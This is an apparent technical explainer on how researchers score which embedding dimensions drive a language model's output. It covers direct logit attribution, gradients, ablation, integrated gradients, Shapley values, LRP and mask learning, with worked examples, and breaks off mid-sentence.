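# Which embedding dimensions drive a language model's output, and when to believe the answer

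## What is an embedding dimension, and when is one relevant?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. The network represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and all further processing is arithmetic on these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of the list as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An embedding dimension is the number at one fixed place in the list, such as the 308th. Since at least the early 2010s, researchers have tried to find out what individual dimensions stand for and which ones a model depends on. They often give each dimension a score and rank them. What the score means depends on choices that are easy to leave unstated,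 and most of these choices can be seen by following a token through the network.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "A report about the Impressionists", after which a good model should prefer "has" to "have" because the subject, "report", is singular, even though the last word before the verb is plural. The example below follows "Impressionists" through the model, assuming that it is a single token.

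The model first looks the token up in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The token's row is its first hidden state. A hidden state is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer, and each layer changes it.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block takes a weighted sum of information from the hidden states of this token and earlier tokens, and adds the result to this token's hidden state. This lets the information that "report" is singular reach the position of "Impressionists", where the model has to predict the verb. The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward network), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry (one common choice turns negative entries into zero), multiplies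 by a second matrix to get back to *d* numbers, and adds those to the hidden state.

Both blocks add their output to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so Elhage and colleagues treat the hidden state as a running total and call it the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original row of the embedding table plus the output of every block so far.

The model applies a final normalisation after the last layer. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the *d* numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both versions the divisor depends on all *d* numbers, so a large change in one dimension rescales the others.

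The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result for a token is its logit, the score the model gives that candidate before it turns scores into probabilities. Write $\hat h_j$ for the normalised value of dimension $j$, and $U_{jw}$ for the entry of the unembedding matrix that links dimension $j$ to token $w$. Leaving aside the constant that some models add, the logit is

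$$z_w = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \hat h_j\, U_{jw}.$$

So each dimension adds one term to the logit of "has" and another to the logit of "have". Ferrando and colleagues omit the final normalisation from their version of this sum, which simplifies the algebra. But in a real model, the terms are independent of one another only if we hold the normalisation's divisor fixed.

A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little unless it is compared with another.

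### Embeddings, neurons and directions

The literature uses "embedding" for at least three objects. The oldest sense is a token's row in the input table, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Many papers also call the later hidden states embeddings, although these vectors depend on context. Elhage and colleagues avoid the word for hidden states, partly because the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens. In search engines and similar systems, an embedding is one vector for a whole text. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to run the text through a network and then take the average or maximum of each dimension across all the tokens. The similarity score for two texts is the dot product of their vectors, with or without normalizing the vectors' lengths. Each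 dimension of these pooled vectors contributes to that score, rather than to the prediction of a next token, and its contribution depends on its values in both texts.

Dimension 308 is a different quantity in the input table, in a hidden state at layer 20 and in a pooled vector, so applying a finding about one to another requires further evidence.

Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for an entry of the longer vector inside the MLP block, after the non-linear function, and call single numbers elsewhere "dimensions" or "units". Each neuron has its own row in the block's second matrix, and when the neuron is active, the block adds a multiple of that row to the residual stream. One neuron can therefore change every dimension of the hidden state, and each dimension collects small amounts from many neurons. By Elhage and colleagues' count, a single MLP block typically has four times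 as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Papers on "important neurons" and "important dimensions" can easily seem to be about the same objects.

Information also doesn't have to line up with single dimensions. A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, computed by multiplying each of the *d* numbers by a weight and adding the results. A single dimension is the special case in which only one weight is non-zero. Ferrando and colleagues cite a well-known pattern in word2vec, a 2013 method that produces one fixed vector per word, in which the difference between the vectors of a country and its capital is roughly the same from one country to the next. That difference is a direction, and it need not lie along a single dimension.

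A basis is the set of axes among which we divide the credit, and single dimensions are only one choice of basis. In theory, we could rotate the axes of the residual stream, and the matrices to match, without changing any output, so dimension 308 would be no more special than a random direction. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that training makes the given axes special, or "privileged", to some degree, so single coordinates may carry meaning.

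### Relevant to what, over what, and compared with what

An attribution score measures how much one component contributed to a chosen output, and it can change with the choice of output. Suppose dimension 308 adds 3 to the logit of "has" and 3 to the logit of "have", perhaps because it raises the logits of verbs in general. (The numbers here and in the next two paragraphs are invented.) The dimension will rank near the top for its contribution to "has", but its score for why the model chose "has" rather than "have" will be zero, because the two effects cancel. The target can also be a property of the text, such as the tense of a sentence or whether its subject is singular or plural. A high score then means that the dimension's value varies with that property.

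A score also needs a specified set of inputs. Suppose the dimension raises "has" over "have" by 2 on half the prompts in a dataset, including the Impressionists prompt, and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Its average contribution is zero, even though it made a difference on every prompt. Averaging the absolute sizes instead would give 2. Both figures are correct, but a developer who wants to explain one wrong answer needs the score for that prompt, and someone who wants to shorten the vectors permanently needs a score over the kind of data the system will process.

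Readers have to guess the comparison more often than any other choice. A value contributed to the output if the output would have been different with another value, called the reference value, in its place. Common reference values are zero, the dimension's average, and its value on another prompt. Replacing the actual value with the reference value and measuring the change in the output is called ablation. For example, suppose an outlier dimension, one whose values are far larger than the rest across many inputs, averages 40 over a dataset and has a value of 41 on the Impressionists prompt. Suppose also that each unit adds 0.1 to the lead of "has" over "have", ignoring normalisation. The dimension's contribution is then 4.1 relative to zero, but only 0.1 relative to its average. If the value is also 41 after "Reports about the Impressionists", where "have" would be correct, the contribution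 relative to that prompt is zero, and the dimension does nothing to distinguish a singular subject from a plural one.

If a dimension is always near 40, setting it to 0 also produces a hidden state that never occurred in training. Ferrando and colleagues warn that ablations of this kind can push a network outside its natural range and so undermine the analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts a more general principle before all its others, which is that how researchers measure something is part of the evidence for what they conclude.

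### A dimension may encode information without the model using it

Saying that a dimension is relevant to a property is a different claim from saying that it is relevant to an output. A dimension encodes a property if one can recover the property from the dimension's value. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. The model uses the dimension if changing its value changes what the model does. A probe cannot show whether the model uses the dimension, because the probe is separate from the model, which may have no equivalent of it.

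A classifier can find a property in a model's vectors even when that property fails to reach the output. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) discusses an early example from machine translation, in which Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained a classifier on the sentence vectors inside a translation system. The classifier recovered the tense about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that some of the information was lost between the vector and the translation. The two percentages alone don't show where, and nobody in that comparison altered the vectors to see what would happen.

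Changing a vector can also affect a model's output even when probes recover little from that vector. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer vectors changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. The experiment swapped whole vectors rather than single dimensions, so it is only a reason for caution about rankings of dimensions.

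Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An ablation may show that the model depends on a component without showing what the component computes. If removing a dimension ruins the choice between "has" and "have", that dimension might encode whether the subject is singular or plural, or it might only keep the hidden state at a scale that the later layers can handle.

### From word intruders to erasure

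The first systematic work on single dimensions tested whether people could make sense of them. It used the word intrusion test, which came from topic models, statistical models that sort the words of a corpus into themes. Researchers soon applied the test to word vectors. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) picked a dimension and ranked the vocabulary by its value on that dimension. They then showed a judge five words in random order, the top four and an intruder from the bottom half of the list that ranked high on some other dimension. If the dimension has a theme, the intruder should stand out. In one item, the words were "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", and the intruder was "identity".

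Three judges found the intruder 57% of the time on average with ordinary word vectors, compared with 20% for guessing. Faruqui and colleagues then converted the vectors into versions ten or twenty times as long, in which more than 90% of the entries were zero, and the judges' average rose to 71%. For example, the top words for one dimension of the original vectors included "combat, guard, honor, bow, trim, naval", while those for one dimension of the converted vectors included "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief".

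The test is still used, with modifications. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that it gives only a yes or no for each dimension, and proposes a graded score based on word categories instead. By 2022, a language model could replace the human judges. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports judgments from both GPT-3.5 and human annotators that the original word2vec dimensions were harder to interpret than a set of new axes computed from the same vectors, which is evidence that interpretability depends on the choice of basis. None of these results measures faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does rather than what people find plausible, because a dimension can have a coherent list of top words and still have no effect on the model's output.

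Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, went at the effect itself. They took 50-dimensional word vectors, some from word2vec and some from GloVe, a rival method, and trained small neural classifiers on them for tasks such as tagging parts of speech, recognising names and predicting how frequent a word is. Then they set one input dimension to zero, left the trained classifier as it was, and recorded how the probability of the correct label changed. With $s(e)$ for the negative logarithm of that probability on example $e$, and $s_{\neg j}(e)$ for the same quantity after erasing dimension $j$, the importance of the dimension over a set of examples $E$ is

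$$I(j) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{s_{\neg j}(e)-s(e)}{s(e)}.$$

(The printed formula has the two terms in the numerator in the opposite order, but that version can never exceed 1, and the paper lists scores as high as 104 when it applies the same measure to whole words.) All three choices are present: the output is the correct label, the range is a dataset, and the reference value is zero. Dividing by $s(e)$ is a fourth choice, and it makes the examples on which the classifier was already confident dominate the average. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.8 scores about 1.1, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 scores about 0.3.

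With word2vec, the pattern of scores differed by task, though related tasks shared some of their top dimensions. For example, part-of-speech tagging and the grouping of words into phrases both relied on dimension 34. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated nearly every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the classifiers, dimension 26 dominated instead. The importance spread over most of the remaining dimensions only after they removed both. The two dimensions correlated with word frequency, dimension 31 more strongly ($R^2$ = 0.55, against 0.27 for dimension 26).

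Yet the classifiers that Li and colleagues trained without dimensions 26 and 31 performed no worse. Their explanation is that frequency is useful and easy to get from these two dimensions, but the remaining 48 hold enough information to replace it. The top score correctly identified what one trained classifier relied on, even though the task didn't require it.

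## How is one dimension's contribution to an output calculated?

Li and colleagues scored a dimension by setting it to zero and running their classifier again. At the last layer of a transformer, a second run may be unnecessary, because the logit is a sum with one readable term per dimension. In earlier layers, dimensions interact before reaching the output, and researchers have proposed several ways to calculate each one's contribution. These methods agree when the path to the output is linear, so we start with that case.

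### Reading the terms of a sum

Direct logit attribution multiplies what a component adds to the final hidden state by the chosen token's column of the unembedding matrix. Ferrando and colleagues give the formula for attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons, but we can apply it to a single dimension too. The contribution of dimension $j$ to the lead of token $w$ over token $o$ is

$$c_j = \hat h_j\, v_j, \qquad v_j = U_{jw}-U_{jo},$$

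where $\hat h_j$ is the dimension's normalised value and $v_j$ is its logit-difference weight. The calculation takes one forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output, and one multiplication per dimension.

Suppose a model has four dimensions, and ignore normalisation for now. The final hidden state is (3, −1, 0.5, 8), and the logit-difference weights for "has" over "have" are (1, −2, 2, 0.1).

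| Dimension | Value | Weight | Contribution relative to zero | Reference value | Contribution relative to the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 6.8 | | 3 |

"Has" leads by 6.8. The fourth dimension would come first if the dimensions were ranked by the size of their values, but it contributes least because its weight is so small.

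The last two columns replace zero with the reference values (1, −1, 0, 8), which could be the hidden state on another prompt. Each dimension's contribution is then $v_j(h_j-h'_j)$, where $h'_j$ is its reference value. The second dimension falls from second place to a tie for last because it has the same value in both states. The scores add up to 3, which is the lead of 6.8 on this prompt minus the lead of 3.8 in the reference state. This ranking therefore explains why the lead is larger on this prompt than in the reference state, whereas the ranking that uses zero explains the whole lead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that studies should always report their reference values, which can also be a random sample from the data or a structured alternative such as a paraphrase.

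In a linear model, changing $h_j$ to $h'_j$ lowers the output by $v_j(h_j-h'_j)$, regardless of the other dimensions' values. Gradients, ablation and the other methods below therefore give the same score. If two of them give different scores for a real model while using the same reference values, the cause is a non-linearity between the dimension and the output.

### The final normalisation

Even at the last layer, one non-linear step remains, which is the normalisation before the unembedding matrix. Suppose the four-dimensional state passes through RMSNorm with all its learned weights equal to 1. RMSNorm divides the state by its root mean square, 4.31, so the lead of "has" becomes 6.8/4.31 = 1.58. Direct logit attribution holds this divisor fixed and gives the fourth dimension 0.8/4.31 = 0.19 of that lead. But if we set the fourth dimension to zero and normalise again, the divisor falls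 to 1.60 and the lead rises to 6/1.60 = 3.75. The fourth dimension was therefore reducing the lead by 2.17, and direct logit attribution gave its contribution the wrong sign. In a state with thousands of dimensions, most have little effect on the divisor, but an outlier dimension can change it a great deal.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens, using a model that classifies videos. When the final normalisation has no offset, the logit depends only on the direction of the hidden state, not its length. A component that only lengthens the hidden state therefore doesn't change the logit, yet the direct reading can still assign it a contribution. In that model, 32–44% of the readout direction had no effect on the logit for this reason.

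Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI. With $r$ for the final residual stream, $c$ for the part a component contributed, $N$ for the normalisation and $v$ for the vector of output weights, the two quantities they compared are

$$\text{true direct effect} = \big(N(r)-N(r-c)\big)\cdot v, \qquad \text{direct logit attribution} = N_{\text{fixed}}(c)\cdot v.$$

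Over 1,000 sequences, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the true effect. Baroni and colleagues then fine-tuned the model while replacing its LayerNorm steps, one after another, with versions that divide by a constant. The error fell to exactly zero. A control model that kept its LayerNorm through the same amount of fine-tuning had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone did not remove the error. The components in this test were attention heads, but the formula is the same for a vector $c$ with a single non-zero entry.

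An error of that size doesn't always invalidate the conclusions. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its direct readings of MLP neurons with a method that redoes the normalisation, and the results changed mostly in magnitude. Researchers still use the shortcut. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, fixes the divisor at its value from the forward pass so that the contributions add up. To rank single dimensions, researchers can redo the normalisation for each one with little compute, because they don't need to run the layers again.

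### Direct and total effects

A dimension at layer 20 can affect the output in two ways. Its value stays in the residual stream and reaches the unembedding matrix as part of the final sum, which is the direct effect. Later blocks also read the value, which changes what they write to the stream. The total effect includes both.

Suppose the first dimension from the example has the value 3 at layer 20. Its weight is 1, so its direct effect is 3. If a later MLP block subtracts half of this value from the third dimension, whose weight is 2, that adds −1.5 × 2 = −3, and the total effect is zero. A researcher can measure the total effect by changing the value and letting every later block recompute its output, or the direct effect by holding the later blocks' outputs fixed while changing the value, which is called path patching. At the last layer there are no later blocks, so the two effects are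 equal.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, tested how much the direct effect misses in two recent open models, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B. They removed what a layer had written at one token position, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted token relative to the average logit. Averaged over layers, direct logit attribution correlated with these measured effects at only 0.08 in the first model and 0.14 in the second. The correlations were slightly higher for attention blocks (0.13 and 0.18) and slightly lower for MLP blocks (0.04 and 0.12). Gu and colleagues conclude that the direct path accounts for only a small part of the effect. They didn't test single dimensions, but the direct effect of a dimension halfway up the model also leaves out whatever the later layers do with it.

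*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a case in which direct logit attribution identified the wrong components. The experiment steered a model's hidden states towards a concept and recorded how often the model detected this and answered "Yes". The components were features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP block using a few active units at a time. The 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" by direct logit attribution had no measurable effect on the detection rate. Removing fewer than 200 features with negative scores cut the rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. These features directly lowered the "Yes" logit, so their effect through later layers must have raised it by more.

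*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), however, checked the direct reading of individual attention heads against ablation on its own test material and found strong agreement, so the reading can evidently work for some components on some tasks. In a middle layer, though, it takes a few ablations to tell whether the reading has worked, because the scores alone don't show it.

### Gradient times activation

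The gradient of an output contains one derivative for each dimension, the rate at which the output changes when that dimension changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the distance from the reference value gives an estimate of the dimension's total effect:

$$g_j = (h_j-h'_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}.$$

The original version uses a reference value of zero, so the score is the gradient times the activation, which gives the method its name. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) takes the reference value from a contrasting prompt instead. Calculating the scores involves running the model forward, choosing an output such as the lead of "has" over "have", and running a backward pass, which computes the derivatives from the output back to the input. One backward pass gives the scores for every dimension at every layer. Using a contrasting prompt requires one more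 forward pass.

The derivative takes the later layers into account. In Gu and colleagues' test, a derivative-based estimate correlated with the measured effects at 0.62 and 0.68, compared with 0.08 and 0.14 for the direct reading. The estimate was more accurate for attention blocks (0.75 and 0.84) than for MLP blocks (0.63 and 0.71). The later layers' response was nearly proportional to what the attention blocks wrote, but much less proportional to what the MLP blocks wrote.

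The method fails when the output has stopped responding. Consider two dimensions and the output

$$f = \min(1,\; x_1+x_2),$$

with actual values (1, 1) and reference values (0, 0). Both dimensions might carry evidence that the subject is singular, for instance, and some later neuron might need only one unit of it. The output is 1 at the actual values and 0 at the reference values. At (1, 1), however, the sum is already 2, and small changes in either dimension do nothing. Both derivatives are zero, and so are both scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a similar function of one variable to argue against gradient scores.

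The scores also depend on where one takes the derivative. At (0, 0) both derivatives are 1, so both scores are 1, and they add up to twice the actual change. Arora and colleagues evaluate the gradient on the actual prompt. Attribution patching, in the form Baroni and colleagues describe, evaluates it on a corrupted prompt, where the model usually gets the answer wrong, to estimate the effect of restoring the original value. In a saturated case, the two methods can give very different scores for the same pair of prompts.

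Normalisation causes a different problem. In the four-dimensional example with RMSNorm, gradient times activation at the final hidden state gives scores of 0.51, 0.44, 0.23 and −1.17 if the divisor isn't held fixed. Apart from rounding, these add up to zero, because their sum measures how the lead changes as the whole state is scaled, and multiplying the state by a positive constant doesn't change the lead. The scores correctly show that the fourth dimension holds the lead down, but they can't be shares of the lead, which is 1.58.

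LayerNorm isn't necessarily the main source of error, though. Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with full reruns at the residual stream before each block. They used 480 prompts in which the model has to choose the correct one of two names. The estimates were no more accurate in the version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm. The researchers attribute the remaining error to the transformer's other non-linear steps.

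### Changing one dimension and running the model again

Ablation of a single dimension avoids the approximation. The score is

$$a_j = f(h) - f(h_{j\leftarrow h'_j}),$$

where $h_{j\leftarrow h'_j}$ is the hidden state with dimension $j$ set to its reference value and every other dimension left alone. Everything above that layer runs again, so the score is a total effect.

In an interchange intervention, the reference value comes from a contrasting prompt. For example, we would run "Reports about the Impressionists", save the value of dimension 308 at layer 20 for the last token, insert it into the run on "A report about the Impressionists", and measure how far the lead of "has" falls. The positions in the two prompts have to correspond, which Baroni and colleagues ensured by keeping all their prompts the same length, with the names in the same places.

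This method risks creating unnatural hidden states, and it requires one forward pass for each dimension in each layer. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, scoring a single token position on one prompt takes 131,072 passes.

For the saturated example, ablation gives the same scores as the gradient. If we set $x_1$ to 0, the sum falls from 2 to 1, and the output stays at 1. The same holds for $x_2$, so both dimensions score zero, although setting both to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution methods, lists ablation as the ground truth for checking the other methods. But ablating one dimension only measures the effect of changing that value while the rest stay fixed, so a dimension with a low score may still contribute to the output if another dimension can make up for its loss.

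Ferrando and colleagues distinguish noising from denoising. In a noising experiment, the researcher puts the contrasting value into the run on the actual prompt, as above. In a denoising experiment, the researcher puts the actual value into the run on the contrasting prompt. In the saturated example, denoising starts from (0, 0), and restoring either dimension raises the output to 1, so each dimension scores 1, compared with 0 under noising. For the product $f = x_1x_2$, with the same actual and reference values, each dimension scores 1 under noising, because replacing either one drops the output to 0, and 0 under denoising, because restoring only one leaves the output at 0.

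### Scores that add up to the change

The output of the saturated example rose by 1 between the reference state and the actual state, and a fair account should presumably divide that 1 between the two dimensions. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, does so by taking the derivative at many points between the two states:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (h_j-h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

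In practice, one moves the state in equal steps along a straight line from the reference to the actual values and computes the output's gradient at each step. A dimension's contribution is its average derivative over these steps multiplied by its total change from the reference value. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calls.

In the example, both dimensions equal $\alpha$ at each point on the line, and the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Each dimension's score is this average times the distance it moves, which is 1, so each scores 0.5.

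These scores add up to the change in the output, and the reason holds for other functions too. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes along the line is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big) = \sum_j (h_j-h'_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}.$$

In the example, this rate is 1 + 1 = 2 until the halfway point and 0 afterwards. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the total change on the left and the sum of the scores on the right:

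$$f(h)-f(h') = \sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j.$$

This property is called completeness, and it holds for any continuous function that is smooth almost everywhere. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign. A score of 0.5, for example, means half a unit of the change in the output. The single ablations above lack this property. Their scores add up to 0 for the saturated function and 2 for the product, although the output changed by 1 in both cases.

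Shapley values reach completeness by another route. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Start with every dimension at its reference value, switch the dimensions to their actual values one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes at each switch. A dimension's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the saturated example, whichever dimension goes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. Grouping the orders by which dimensions come before $j$ gives the usual formula,

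$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d$ dimensions and $f(S)$ is the output with the dimensions in $S$ at their actual values and the rest at their reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $j$. With two dimensions, the formula is just the average of the denoising score and the noising score, which is why it gives 0.5 for the product as well. Within any order, the changes add up to the whole difference between the two states, so the averages do too.

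Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the dimensions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with actual values (1, 3) and reference values (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the entire change of 1 to the first dimension, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference values to the actual ones. Shapley values give 0.5 to each, because the output stays at zero until both dimensions have switched to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues say that choosing between these answers seems somewhat subjective. They prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to dimensions with equal values and interchangeable roles. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that scores are faithful to the model. Arora and colleagues discuss a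 2024 theorem showing that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour.

Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of the $d$ dimensions, and $2^d$ runs are too many to compute for a hidden state. Researchers can instead sample random orders in which to add the dimensions, but each order takes about as many runs as there are dimensions. They also have to decide what it means for a dimension to be absent. Sarpong and Commey contrast inserting reference values for the absent dimensions with averaging the output over cases where the remaining dimensions have their observed values. The two methods generally agree only if the dimensions are statistically independent, and there is no reason to expect a hidden state's dimensions to be.

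Integrated gradients is practical to compute, but zero is a poor reference value if the state is then normalised. The zero vector has no direction, and near zero the result depends heavily on the small constant that models add to prevent division by zero. In the four-dimensional example with RMSNorm, the fourth dimension scores −7.9 if that constant is 0.00001 and −9.3 if it is 0.000001, although the lead on the actual prompt is 1.58 either way. The scores are complete in both cases. Using a hidden state from another prompt as the reference avoids the problem, as long as the line between the two states doesn't pass close to zero.

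The proof above moves the hidden state itself along a straight line. For components inside the network, Arora and colleagues' formula instead moves the model's input in a straight line between the two prompts and takes the gradient at the internal component along the way. The hidden state then follows a curve, and the scores may not add up exactly.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients scores with ablation effects for tokens in responses from two open models. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token in ten sampled responses. The suggested explanation is that most tokens had scores near zero, where noise matters more. A ranking of thousands of dimensions probably has the same weakness, so its top places may be stable while the order further down means little.

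### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, starts with the output score and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among its inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed to it. For an input with value $a_i$, connected to unit $k$ by the weight $w_{ik}$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_m a_m w_{mk}}\,R_k .$$

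In the linear example, the rule divides 6.8 into 3, 2, 1 and 0.8. The total stays the same from layer to layer if the share of any constant offsets is included. The calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

The rule can become unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a unit, their sum is 0.1, and the rule assigns them 50 times and −49 times the unit's relevance. A common fix is to add a small constant to the denominator.

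*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that, in networks whose non-linear functions consist of straight pieces, LRP is equivalent to gradient times activation with a reference value of zero. LRP therefore gives zero to both dimensions of the saturated example, and the offset inside the function receives all the relevance. The same paper introduced DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) developed further. DeepLIFT replaces the derivative at a point with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference state. In the saturated example, the sum rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and each dimension scores 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues object to both LRP and DeepLIFT because two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores.

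Transformers also pose a problem because an attention block multiplies two quantities that both depend on the hidden states. For a product, gradient times activation assigns the full output to each factor, so the total is twice the output. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, instead gives each factor half the relevance. Arora and colleagues describe AttnLRP as gradient times activation with manual changes to the backward pass. It therefore takes no more compute than a gradient, but only a test can show whether the changes bring the scores closer to measured effects.

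The table shows the computation needed to score all 4,096 dimensions of one hidden state, and the scores for the two small functions at (1, 1) relative to (0, 0).

| Method | Cost | Scores for min(1, x₁ + x₂) | Scores for x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Single ablation (noising) | 4,097 forward passes | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
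| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | about 4,096 forward passes per sampled order | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0 and 0 | depends on the rule for products |

The table omits direct logit attribution because it works only when the output is a sum over the dimensions. It also omits Arora and colleagues' own method, which learns a mask over the components, because that method requires training.

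### From dimensions to tokens

Most published attributions for language models show one score per token, typically as coloured words. Gradient methods first produce a score for every dimension of every token's embedding, as Ferrando and colleagues note. Researchers then combine each token's scores, either by adding up the products of gradient and activation or by taking the length of the gradient vector.

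Suppose the products for "report" are (4, −3, 0, 0) and those for "Impressionists" are (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Both sum to 1, so the two tokens get the same score. But two dimensions of "report" have large effects that mostly cancel, and changing either one would shift the output far more than changing any dimension of "Impressionists". The length of the gradient vector avoids the cancellation but loses the sign, so it doesn't distinguish a token that lowers the output from one that raises it. Neither the sum nor the length shows whether two tokens act through the same dimensions.

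Anyone who wants to rank dimensions can instead add the products over tokens or leave them separate. The token score is safer in one respect. Rotating the axes need not change any output, and it leaves the sum for each token the same, but it changes the scores of individual dimensions.

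## Can a ranking be learned, and do the methods agree?

Mask learning searches for a ranking through training, whereas every method so far applies a fixed formula to a finished model and sorts the results. It gives each component a trainable weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the component unchanged, a weight of 0 replaces its value with the one from a contrasting prompt, and a weight in between blends the two. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the model still gives "has" a higher probability than "have" after "A report about the Impressionists", even though much of its internal state comes from "Reports about the Impressionists".

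Older versions add a penalty for each component that stays, because otherwise little would push training to replace the components that can be replaced without harm. Arora and colleagues note that the penalty takes a lot of tuning, training can be unstable, and each run yields a set of one size rather than a ranking. To cover many sizes with two older methods, they had to train a series of masks for each task, which took about 50 times as much compute as their own method. The training didn't force smaller sets to sit inside larger ones, but on average 97% of a smaller set's components also appeared in the larger set for one method, and 90% for the other. A single ranking therefore seems to lose little, at least for the MLP blocks and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) used in those runs.

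### A budget that changes at every step

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues named after the nesting dolls, drops the penalty and trains for all sizes at once. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each step, the method draws a pair of prompts and a random budget $k$, the number of components that may keep their values. It converts the scores $s_i$ into weights with

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k,$$

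where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $c_k$ is the same for all components, and the method searches for the value that makes the weights add up to the budget.

Suppose four components have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. With a budget of 2, the constant is −0.5 and the weights are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. With a budget of 1, the constant is about −1.89 and the weights are 0.53, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05. A larger budget raises every weight but never changes their order, so one set of scores can be used for every budget.

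The method then runs the model on the actual prompt and replaces each component's value with the blend

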